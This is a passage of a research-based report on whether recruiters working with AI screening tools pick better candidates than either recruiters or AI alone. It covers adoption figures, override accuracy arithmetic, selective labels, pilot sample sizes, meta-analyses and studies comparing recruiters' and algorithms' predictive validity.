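# Recruiters working with AI: whether the two together choose candidates better than either alone

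## How recruiters use AI and what "better together" can mean

AI-assisted recruitment is the use of software to score, rank, recommend or question job candidates. A recruiter, who screens applicants and draws up a shortlist, usually sees the software's output and can accept or reject it. "Better together" can mean that a recruiter with AI picks better candidates than she would alone, or that she picks better candidates than the AI would alone. People often confuse the two. Most hiring studies compare recruiters with and without AI but never let the AI choose by itself, so they can test only the first.

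### One vacancy, from application to hire

Suppose a firm needs a junior accountant. The hiring manager, who will supervise the new person, tells the recruiter what the job requires. The recruiter writes the advertisement, now often with a language model. In *Who hired this bot?* (2025), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, human resources staff describe using generative AI for job ads, interview questions, work-sample tasks and rejection letters, none of which involves judging a candidate.

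The Institute of Student Employers, a British employers' body, reports 141 applications for every graduate role and 96 for every apprenticeship (ISE, 2026). At five minutes each, 141 resumes would take a recruiter nearly twelve hours. Many will also look alike because applicants use language models too, and HIIG notes that the resulting polish makes candidates harder to assess.

Resume-screening software extracts qualifications and work history from each resume, compares them with the job description and gives the applicant a score, a rank or a yes/no. Here, an AI recommendation means any such output that a recruiter sees and may accept or reject. Not all screening software is AI. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) distinguishes automation, which applies preset rules ("no accounting qualification, no interview"), from AI, which learns from data how to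 rank or filter more complex material.

The recruiter may also search a jobs site or the firm's own files for people who never applied, and the tool returns a recommended list of candidates. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, point out that an "AI match score" can measure different things, such as whether a person meets the stated requirements or whether she is likely to answer a message. It helps to know which of these the list is sorted by, because a candidate who is likely to reply may not be able to do the job.

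Say the recruiter cuts the pool to fifteen candidates. Traditionally, she would then phone each of them. In an AI-run interview, software asks the questions instead, by voice or in writing, and produces a report for the recruiter (a later section covers these interviews in detail). In a recorded interview, the candidate films answers to fixed questions without a live interviewer, and in the automated version software scores the recording. Either way, the recruiter gets one more recommendation about each candidate.

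She sends five names to the hiring manager, who interviews them and decides. The hiring manager never meets 136 of the 141 applicants, which is why the screening stage matters so much and why most research on recruiters and AI focuses on it.

### How common the tools are

The most useful recent US figures come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the professional body for human resources staff, polled its research panel in December 2025. In the survey, 39% of respondents had AI in their human resources function, and 27% of organisations used it in recruiting, more than in any other HR area. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% had AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM did not weight the answers to match employers at large, and it gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, so the figures are rough.

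The 27% covers everything from resume parsing to interview scheduling, but it leaves out a lot of older, rule-based filtering. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 2021 survey of American, British and German executives by Fuller and colleagues. Among those with a recruitment management system, more than 90% used it to filter or rank applicants, and 88% agreed that it screens out qualified people whose resumes do not match the job description exactly.

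*Graduate jobs and recruitment reality* (Tyler, 2025) breaks down the use of AI and automation in British recruitment by stage. It draws on ISE's 2025 survey of 155 member employers, mostly larger ones, which received over 1.8 million applications for some 31,000 roles. People still ran in-person interviews, group tasks and role plays almost entirely by themselves (94–100% fully human). Automation was more common in tests with clear scoring keys, and 57% of numerical reasoning tests were fully automated. AI rarely worked alone, reaching 15% for game-based assessments. Employers most often combined people and systems in strengths-based tests (42%). Of the employers surveyed, 62% expected to use AI in recruitment within five years.

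Neither SHRM's nor ISE's write-up gives separate shares for resume scores, recommended lists, AI-run interviews or scored recordings. PennWest's *AI in the Job Search* (2026), a university careers page, offers indirect evidence on scored recordings. It cites a consultancy's spring 2026 survey in which more than 40% of students said they had declined an AI-powered recorded video interview. Students can only decline interviews they are offered, so the format is probably not rare in graduate hiring, but the figure doesn't show what share of employers use it. Candidates probably overestimate how widely employers use AI. ISE's *Students use AI to compete yet oppose AI assessment* describes a survey in which 95% of respondents believed that employers use AI to shortlist.

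Employers say AI mostly gives them speed. In the ISE survey, 94% said it made recruitment faster and more efficient. Among American respondents, 87% told SHRM that AI had improved their efficiency, but on decision-making 41% reported a slight improvement and 50% reported none. Those answers are impressions, and they cover all human resources work, not just recruiting. They also compare people using AI with the same people not using it, rather than with AI working alone. Firms are unlikely to produce better numbers soon, since 56% of respondents said their organisations do not formally measure whether their AI investments succeed.

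### Three things to compare

Suppose we knew which of 100 applicants would do the job well. A recruiter working alone correctly advances or rejects 70 of them, and the AI alone gets 80 right. The recruiter gets 76 right when she sees the AI's recommendations.

The recruiter judges six more applicants correctly with the tool than without it, which is augmentation. Complementarity requires the recruiter with AI to beat both the recruiter alone and the AI alone. Here she judges four fewer applicants correctly than the AI alone, so complementarity fails, and a firm that cared only about correct decisions would do best to take her out of the process. A study that tested recruiters only with and without the tool would correctly report the gain of six, but it would miss the shortfall of four because it didn't test the AI alone.

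The gap comes from her overrides, the decisions in which she goes against the recommendation: she made fourteen, and only five were right, an override accuracy of 36%. (The next section works through this arithmetic.)

The example unrealistically assumes that somebody knows the right answer for all 100 people. In practice, researchers often judge a selection method by its predictive validity, the correlation between a selection score and a later outcome such as job performance. But a firm sees job performance only for the people it hired, so its data can't show whether a rejected accountant would have been excellent. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. It makes the AI-alone comparison especially difficult, because the AI may favour people whom past recruiters rejected.

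### How a recruiter can go wrong with a recommendation

Over-reliance means accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong. For example, the tool gives a qualified accountant a low score because it doesn't recognize her foreign certificate, and the recruiter turns her down. Under-reliance means rejecting a recommendation that is right. For example, the tool ranks a self-taught bookkeeper near the top, but the recruiter rejects him because he has no degree, although he would have done well. In the example of the 100 applicants, the recruiter accepted fifteen of the AI's twenty wrong recommendations and rejected nine of its eighty correct ones.

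These two terms describe results and don't imply that the recruiter was at fault. A recruiter can check a wrong recommendation carefully and still accept it because nothing in the file reveals the error. Psychologists have separate names for the habits that may cause these results.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less carefully because it is usually right. For example, after two hundred sensible rankings, a recruiter stops opening the resumes at the bottom of the list. Automation bias is giving automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants, as when a recruiter reads a candidate's excellent work sample but still bases her decision on the AI's middling score. The two overlap, but they may need different remedies, because a recruiter with automation bias may already have looked at all the evidence that a complacent one skipped.

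The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that is at least as accurate. It often sets in after people see the algorithm err. For example, a recruiter who sees the tool rank one clearly unsuitable applicant first might go back to sorting every resume by hand, even though she makes more mistakes than the tool does. Wang and colleagues cite the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey as the standard evidence that people abandon algorithms in this way.

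### Why a firm may keep a person anyway

A firm that knew its own figures were 70, 80 and 76 might still keep the recruiter, and that would not necessarily be a mistake.

An employer may have to answer for rejections made by its software, and research gives it little support for leaving the final decision to that software. Wang and colleagues mention a federal age-discrimination claim over automatic rejections, which iTutorGroup settled in 2023 by agreeing to pay $365,000. Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on recruitment AI and found none that establishes that a system can safely make the final hiring decision. They chose the 40 to trace the field's development, so their review does not cover all the research.

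The law also encourages a human role, but unevenly. According to Wang and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of specified recruitment systems. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, along with rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have the tool audited for bias and to tell candidates how they can ask to be assessed in another way, but employers do not have to agree to such requests. It is doubtful how much these rules affect employers' daily practice. In the American states that regulate AI in employment, 57% of human resources professionals told SHRM that they did not know of the rules.

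On the applicants' side, The Global Recruiter's *Majority think AI job sift is ‘unacceptable’* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 64% of the public called it unacceptable for employers to narrow down applications with AI. The poll cannot show what people would give up to have a human involved. An experiment by Wang and colleagues (September 2026) comes closer to measuring that.

The study is a conjoint experiment, which estimates how much each feature of an option matters to people from the choices they make between whole options. The researchers showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. They randomly and independently varied six features of the systems: who decides, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it offers an explanation,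 a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after rejection, and an independent bias audit.

| Change to the hiring system | Change in the probability that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | +0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
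| Human re-review after rejection | +0.156 |
| Human evaluation available from the outset | +0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation of the decision | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

The 0.287 means that a system was about 29 percentage points more likely to be picked when a human decided after AI suggestions than when AI decided alone, averaged over the other features in its description. It does not mean that 29% of job seekers want a human to decide. Wrongly rejecting two fewer of every ten qualified applicants raised a system's chance of being picked by about as much.

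Applicants did not want a human involved more strongly when the system made more mistakes. The advantage of having a human involved was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The value of the re-review, the feature most plainly meant for fixing errors, hardly changed either. If applicants wanted a human only to catch mistakes, they should have wanted one more as mistakes became more common. Wang and colleagues take this as consistent with people valuing the procedure partly for its own sake, as a matter of standing and respect, but add that the design cannot rule out other explanations. For instance, applicants may doubt that an appeal does much good in a system that errs so often.

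The participants came from the online panel Prolific, their choices were hypothetical and had no consequences for them, and they could not refuse both systems. Real job seekers who need the work will often apply whichever system a firm uses. Still, the result gives a firm that competes for applicants a decent reason to keep a recruiter in the process, even where she doesn't improve accuracy.

The experiment does not show that the recruiter improves accuracy. The researchers set each system's error rate separately from who made the decision, so they did not compare the accuracy of a recruiter using AI with that of either alone. The experiment also left open how closely the recruiter looks at applications. Job seekers preferred "AI suggests" to "AI screens first" by only 0.030, although under screening no person sees the applications that the AI rejects. Human review may not help either. Wang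 and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers deferred to the recommendation they were supposed to check, and one, by Sele and Chugunova (2024), in which reviewers' interventions made the decisions less accurate.

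## How to test whether the pair beats either alone

A recruiter who sees an AI recommendation changes the result only when she overrides it. To find out whether she improves on the AI, a firm has to work out how many of her overrides were right. This is difficult mostly because the firm never sees some candidates' outcomes.

### The override rule

Take decisions with two options, advance or reject. When the recruiter accepts the recommendation, she is right if the AI is right and wrong if it is wrong. When she overrides it, she picks the other option, so she either corrects a wrong recommendation or overturns a right one. Adding this up over all candidates gives:

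Accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the AI + wrong recommendations corrected − right recommendations overturned

The last two terms are shares of all candidates. Suppose a tool is right about 800 of 1,000 candidates and the recruiter overrides it 150 times. If 90 of those overrides are right, she removes 90 errors and adds 60, so the pair gets 800 + 90 − 60 = 830 right. If only 60 are right, the pair gets 800 + 60 − 90 = 770. With 75 right, she matches the tool. So when both kinds of error are equally bad, the pair beats the tool only if more than half of the overrides are right. The number of overrides affects only the size of the gain or loss.

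It is hard for a recruiter to be right in even half of her overrides. If she picked her 150 overrides at random, she would be right about 20% of the time, because the tool is wrong about 20% of candidates. To get 90 of the 150 right, she has to catch 45% of the tool's 200 errors while overturning only 7.5% of its 800 correct recommendations. Better tools make this harder. A tool that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors per 1,000 candidates, so a recruiter who overrode it 150 times would lower its accuracy even if she caught every error.

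The formula does not include the recruiter's accuracy when she works alone. Someone who gets 70% right by herself can still improve a tool that gets 80% right if she knows something the tool doesn't, such as what a foreign certificate is worth, and overrides it only when that knowledge applies. But complementarity also requires the pair to beat the recruiter alone. If she would have got 840 right without the tool, a pair that gets 830 right does better than the AI but worse than she would have done alone.

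The rule also requires a definite yes or no from the AI. If the tool produces scores, the firm has to decide beforehand what the AI alone would have done with them, such as advancing the top fifteen. On a shortlist of fixed length, overrides come in pairs, because adding one person means dropping another. Replacing an unsuitable candidate with a suitable one counts as two right overrides, and the reverse counts as two wrong ones. Replacing a candidate with an equally good one counts as one right and one wrong override, which cancel out.

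### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

Rejecting a good candidate and advancing a bad one rarely cost a firm the same amount, so a recruiter who overrides the AI usually doesn't break even at 50% accuracy. When she rescues a candidate the AI rejected, the firm avoids missing a good candidate if she is right and takes on a bad one if she is wrong. She breaks even when her accuracy on rescues equals the cost of a bad candidate divided by the sum of the two costs. When she vetoes a candidate the AI recommended, her break-even accuracy is the cost of missing a good candidate divided by the same sum.

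If choosing a bad candidate does three times as much harm as missing a good one, rescues help on balance only when more than 75% of them are right, while vetoes help when more than 25% are. Suppose the recruiter with 60 right overrides out of 150 made 120 vetoes, 50 of them right, and 30 rescues, 10 of them right. Counting a missed good candidate as one unit of harm, her vetoes prevent 150 units and cause 70, and her rescues prevent 10 and cause 60. She leaves the firm 30 units better off than the AI alone would, even though the pair makes 30 more mistakes.

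Which mistake is worse depends on the hiring stage. An unsuitable person who gets through resume screening wastes an hour of an interviewer's time, whereas an unsuitable hire can cost months of salary. Missing a good candidate may do the firm little harm if twenty others could do the job equally well, although it harms the candidate a great deal. A firm should probably write down how heavily it weighs one mistake against the other before it sees any results, since it could otherwise choose the weighting that makes the tool look best.

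### What counts as a right decision

In practice a firm has to use a stand-in for whether a candidate was suitable.

| Outcome | Who has one | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Objective test, such as a marked work sample | Every applicant, if the firm tests them all | Anything outside the test, such as reliability |
| Blind final interview, in which the interviewer doesn't know whether the recruiter used AI | People on the shortlist | Interviewers' own errors, and everyone screened out earlier |
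| Job offer | People the firm interviewed | Whether the person can do the job |
| Retention | People the firm hired | Whether those who stay are any good, and why others leave |
| Job performance | People the firm hired | Everyone else, and any bias in managers' ratings |

The outcomes lower in the table are mostly closer to what the firm cares about, but the firm has data on them for fewer people. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company, which interviewed about 50 of every 1,000 applicants and hired about five. The researchers had little information on how hires performed, so they counted an applicant as high quality if the firm would hire her and she would accept. That is a reasonable measure for a firm that wants fewer wasted interviews. But if the firm's interviewers overrate elite degrees, a tool that also overrates them will look accurate.

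Hiring managers may go easier on candidates they know an AI recommended, and a blind final interview avoids this problem. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) used blind final interviews in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, a study of hiring for four technical jobs. They randomly assigned each of 1,108 applicants who had completed an AI-run interview to one of two groups of recruiters. One group saw the resume and an automated resume score, and the other also saw a report on the AI interview. Hiring managers who did not know about the experiment then passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it.

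The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34. More than a thousand candidates entered the experiment, but only the 140 who were shortlisted could supply an outcome. The experiment compared recruiters who had the report with recruiters who didn't, so it is evidence of augmentation. Aka and colleagues did not have the AI draw up a shortlist by itself, and they had no data on how people performed once hired.

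### Selective labels, and a way to work despite them

The missing outcomes matter more because they are not missing at random. The recruiter decides whose outcomes the firm will see, partly on grounds that nobody records. This problem, known as selective labels, directly affects the override rule. The firm eventually finds out whether a recruiter was right to hire someone the AI rejected, but not whether she was right to reject someone the AI recommended.

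*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a firm can learn from a test that meets three requirements. The AI must produce a recommendation for every case, whether or not anyone looks at it. The firm must choose at random whether the human sees the recommendation. And showing it must affect the outcome only by changing the human's decision, which in hiring means that neither the candidates nor the people who later assess them should know whether the recruiter saw it.

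Suppose a firm randomly splits 1,000 applicants into two groups of 500, and a recruiter advances 100 from each, using AI for only one group. Of the 100 she advances, 55 turn out to be suitable without the AI and 65 with it. Nobody knows how many suitable people she rejected in either group, but because the split was random, the groups should contain about the same number of suitable people. If she advanced ten more of them with the AI, she must have rejected about ten fewer. She also advanced ten fewer unsuitable people, so with the AI she made about 20 fewer errors per 500 applicants, which raises her accuracy by about four percentage points. The firm can calculate this difference even though it can't calculate her accuracy with or without the AI. If one kind of error is more harmful than the other, the firm can weight the two reductions accordingly.

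The AI alone is harder to judge, because in this design it never makes the decisions. Suppose the AI would also have advanced 100 people from the second group. The recruiter advanced 80 of them, and 56 of those turned out to be suitable. She rejected the other 20, so we don't know whether they were suitable. If none of them was, the AI alone would have found 56 suitable people, and if all of them were, it would have found 76. The recruiter with AI found 65, so we can't tell from these data which did better. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the design can give only a range like this. They narrow it by also using the group in which the recruiter didn't see the AI's recommendation, since she may have advanced similar candidates there. The range is narrower the more often the recruiter and the AI agree.

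Ben-Michael and colleagues tried the method on a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can go free on a signature. The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment, scores the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, showing judges its recommendation made them agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change how often they were wrong. The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. The data clearly favoured the judge alone over the algorithm alone if an unnecessary bail order counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a new crime, and were inconclusive below that ratio. The researchers call these interim results an illustration of the method. The study's design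 carries over to hiring, but its results for judges using a simple risk score are weak evidence about recruiters using a modern one.

The method can be applied to hiring, but it doesn't fit as well. It assumes that the decision in one case doesn't depend on which other cases came with a recommendation. A judge can release everyone who deserves it, but a recruiter has a limited number of places, say fifteen, so a strong candidate recommended by the AI may displace someone from the group without recommendations. Giving each group its own shortlist, as Aka and colleagues did, removes most of that problem. Hiring also leaves far more outcomes missing. When a firm rejects 95% of applicants, even a modest number of disagreements can make the range for the AI alone too wide to be useful.

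The most direct remedy is to advance some of the disputed candidates anyway. In the example, interviewing the 20 vetoed people would replace the range of 56 to 76 with a single number, and if fewer than nine proved suitable, the recruiter would have beaten the AI. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, did something close to this at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm randomly overrode the human screeners' choices of whom to interview, so the company saw how candidates its screeners would have rejected performed in interviews and, if hired, on the job. The interviews were double-blind. A firm that does this must be willing to use some of its interviews on people its recruiters don't want.

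A firm that can't run an experiment may still learn something from how it assigns work. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received cases roughly at random and could see an algorithm's recommendation. Some judges released many more people than others, and the lenient judges' cases showed what happens to defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained. By extrapolating from those cases, the researchers estimated how many of the people the algorithm would have released would have missed court or committed a new crime. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a strict judge would otherwise look skilled merely for detaining more people.

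Of these judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding at random. The other 10% beat it. Hiring studies usually lack this comparison of the pair with the AI alone. The result suggests that a few people's overrides can be useful even when the average override is not. Using this approach with recruiters would require applications to be assigned to them at random and some recruiters to be much more lenient than others. It would also require much more extrapolation, because judges release most defendants, while recruiters reject most applicants.

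### Designing a pilot

Suppose a firm thinks that its recruiters make the right decision 75% of the time and hopes that a tool will raise this to 80%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise if the rise is real (the test's power), and it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. The standard formula for the number of decisions in each arm, meaning each group in the experiment, is:

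(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The first bracket reflects the chosen error rates, the second bracket reflects the variation in right-or-wrong results, and 0.05 is the difference the firm wants to detect. Because that difference is squared, detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

This formula assumes that all decisions are independent, but decisions by the same recruiter are correlated because some recruiters are better than others. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of decisions per recruiter and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same recruiter. With 44 decisions each and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.86, and the firm needs about 2,030 decisions, or 46 recruiters, in each arm. If the correlation is 0.05, it needs 78 recruiters in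 each arm. At a correlation of 0.02, doubling the load to 88 resumes per recruiter only reduces the number of recruiters needed in each arm from 46 to 34.

Few firms can assign 92 recruiters to a pilot, so most pilots will be too small to detect a five-point gain. An experiment with 181 recruiters, covered in a later section, is unusually large for this field. A firm needs fewer recruiters if each one works both with and without the tool, because her results with it can be compared with her own results without it. However, a month with the tool may change how she judges candidates without it. It's safer to have recruiters do the unaided half first, although any general improvement with practice will then look like an effect of the AI. Smaller employers could also pool their data through a vendor or an industry body.

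Adding an AI-alone comparison takes almost no extra work. The firm runs the tool in the background on every application in both arms and records its recommendations. The comparison between the pair and the AI then depends only on the decisions where recruiters override the AI. Distinguishing an override accuracy of 60% from 50% takes about 194 overrides. If recruiters override 15% of recommendations, that requires roughly 1,290 decisions, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between recruiters. A pilot big enough to test for augmentation is therefore usually big enough to test for complementarity too, so there is little reason to leave out the AI-alone comparison.

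All of this requires an outcome for every decision, including the rejections. The simplest source is a work-sample test that every applicant takes, marked by someone who sees neither the recruiter's decision nor the AI's. The firm would have to withhold the results from both the recruiters and the AI until the pilot ends. For some jobs, the test is good enough that the firm should just select on it. Where the test measures only part of the job, the firm could send a random sample of the candidates on whom the recruiter and the AI disagree to a blind final interview, and follow anyone hired for a year as a check.

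Before the pilot starts, the firm should set the AI's cut-off, the cost ratio and the main outcome. Each arm should advance the same number of people per vacancy. If recruiters with the tool advance 20 people and recruiters without it advance 15, the first group's pass rate may be lower only because they went further down the list.

*AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026) is a trial that was registered in August and will run until the end of 2027. The researchers plan to assign 1,304 applicants at random to four groups of 326. The groups differ in whether applicants get training in AI skills, and in whether their CVs are assessed by an AI tool and then a recruiter or by people alone. The main outcomes are test scores, CV scores, interview rankings and interview results. The researchers will also track retention, productivity and performance reviews at three, six and twelve months, which few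 hiring studies do.

The trial has no group in which the AI alone judges the CVs, so it can show augmentation but not complementarity. Its smallest detectable effect is also large, at 0.40 standard deviations. The hires that Cowgill's algorithm added were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, so the trial could easily miss a benefit that is useful to a firm.

### What such comparisons have found across fields

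Outside hiring, enough experiments have compared people alone, AI alone and the two together for their results to be averaged. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 effect sizes. It puts accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

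| The pair compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of human alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
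| The better of the two, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, people did clearly better with AI than without it, which this report calls augmentation. But the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so the experiments did not find complementarity. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies that report such a gain. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

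The subgroup results matter more for recruiters than the averages do. Screening is a decision task, meaning a choice among fixed options, and on such tasks the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. On creation tasks, such as writing a text, the pair did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Who was better alone made an even bigger difference. The pair beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI outperformed people.

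Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks, with the same interface and pool of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They gained 14 points from using it, but their overrides left accuracy 4 points below the AI's. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so their overrides raised accuracy 17 points above the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That fits the override rule but is still a hypothesis. The experiments they describe also varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to results in any one workplace.

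Those studies mostly predate today's language models. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the numbers and update the averages. It covers only generative AI, so it leaves out the simpler scoring models in many older screening tools. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results up to October 26, 2026, from 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers. At least in the published experiments, newer AI has not changed the pattern, as the pair still beat people alone, by an average effect size of 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

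The second figure rests on much less data than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded. The automated process probably also introduces some errors. When Vaccaro and colleagues had a second AI model recheck samples of 30 papers, its decisions matched 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the final inclusion decisions, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted results.

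A more serious objection is that these experiments give participants little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. They found that a typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and without ever learning which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers during the task. Without that feedback, participants can't discover when the AI tends to fail, which would explain why they override it poorly.

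In the studies with such feedback, the pair scored 0.12 against the better of the two alone, compared with −0.17 in the studies without it, but the evidence for a real difference was weak. The evidence was stronger when the AI also explained its recommendations. In those studies, the pair scored 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. However, the 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped the pair. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

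If they are right, the average results understate how well people and AI could do together, but perhaps not how well recruiters do with AI now. A recruiter learns how her hires turned out only months later, if at all, and hardly ever learns what happened to the people she rejected. These selective labels make it hard for her to learn from her overrides, and hard for researchers to judge them.

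## How well recruiters and algorithms choose when each works alone

In the made-up example, the recruiter got 70 of 100 decisions right by herself and the AI got 80. Formulas and AI usually do better than people in real comparisons too. Most of the studies below compare a person working alone with a formula or an AI working alone. They provide the two baselines that a recruiter with AI would have to beat, but they don't show what happens when she sees the AI's recommendation.

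### Fixed rules against expert judgement

Psychologists began comparing human judgement with fixed procedures long before modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and forms a judgement. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure produces the prediction. Grove and Meehl (1996) still used those definitions in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. By then researchers had run 136 comparisons of the two methods in many fields. According to Meehl's 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, no more than 5% of them found human judgement more accurate.

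*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) averaged the results of 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. Each study gave an expert and a formula much the same information about the same people, and the formula could not use anything that the expert lacked. For job performance, the formulas had an average predictive validity of 0.44 and the experts 0.28. Suppose a firm hires the top tenth of its applicants, and both scores and performance follow a bell curve. Its average hire would perform 0.77 standard deviations better than the average applicant if it used the formula, and 0.49 better if it used the expert.

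Experts lose accuracy partly because they weigh the same facts differently from one candidate to the next. A recruiter might rely on the test score for one applicant and on the interview for another. Researchers can estimate her usual weights from her past ratings and apply them identically to everyone. Kuncel and colleagues point out that such a formula consistently predicts better than the person it imitates. The research they cite finds that her insights into particular candidates, which might justify departing from the formula, add little or nothing to its accuracy.

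Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. The formulas still depended on people, because a formula can only combine information that somebody has already put into numbers. A modern screening tool has to read the resume or interview itself, which is harder than combining numbers.

### Recruiters and an AI tool score the same interviews

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested a tool that does this. From April 2024 they advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and 3,296 people applied. The researchers invited most of them, chosen at random, to a recorded interview with five standard questions. A commercial AI tool and professional evaluators from an international recruitment firm scored the same 1,019 of the completed interviews. They used the same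 scale and the same criteria, such as communication and adaptability. The evaluators watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool worked only from transcripts.

About a year later, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them. The table shows how many percentage points more likely an applicant was to have each outcome if her score was one standard deviation higher. In the last two columns, both scores are in the same statistical model, so each figure is what one score adds once the other is known.

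| Outcome after 12 months | AI score alone | Recruiter's score alone | AI score, given the recruiter's | Recruiter's score, given the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 | +6.8 | +0.9 |
| Employed, among those unemployed when they applied | +7.9 | +1.2 | +8.8 | −2.0 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 | +7.7 | −4.0 |

Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters'. The ratio is slightly under two for new jobs, and the recruiters' scores predicted almost nothing about the other outcomes. Neither set of scores predicted well, though. The AI's scores explained 2% of the variation in who found a new job and the recruiters' scores 0.6%, which correspond to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.08. When one model includes both scores, the difference in how well they predict new jobs is only borderline significant.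 The difference is clearest for senior titles, but the researchers had not registered that outcome in advance, and some applicants may have held a senior title before they applied.

The last column, the most relevant to complementarity, shows that a formula using both scores predicted new jobs no better than the AI's score alone. The recruiter's score added an estimated 0.9 points, which is almost nothing, though its contribution could plausibly be as high as 5. Avery and colleagues did not show recruiters the AI's scores, so their experiment didn't test how well the two would do together.

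The recruiters and algorithms would also have shortlisted different people. The table shows the share of men and of underrepresented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic applicants in this sample).

| Group | Men | Underrepresented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored | 58.8% | 32.4% |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| AI's top quarter | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Recruiters' top tenth | 62.9% | 30.0% |
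| AI's top tenth | 42.2% | 42.0% |

The recruiters' shortlist had about the same shares of women and minority applicants as the pool, and the AI's had larger shares. These shares don't show which list was fairer, because the groups may have differed in how well they interviewed. Avery and colleagues also checked whether the recruiters' or the AI's scores predicted careers better for one gender or ethnic group than for another, and found no difference.

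### Three weaknesses in the recruiters' scores

The recruiters' scores depended on the time of day. Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews over 15 days in random order, so evening candidates should have been no better than morning ones. Yet scores started low in the late morning, rose around midday and rose again in the evening. They also predicted new jobs less well as the day went on.

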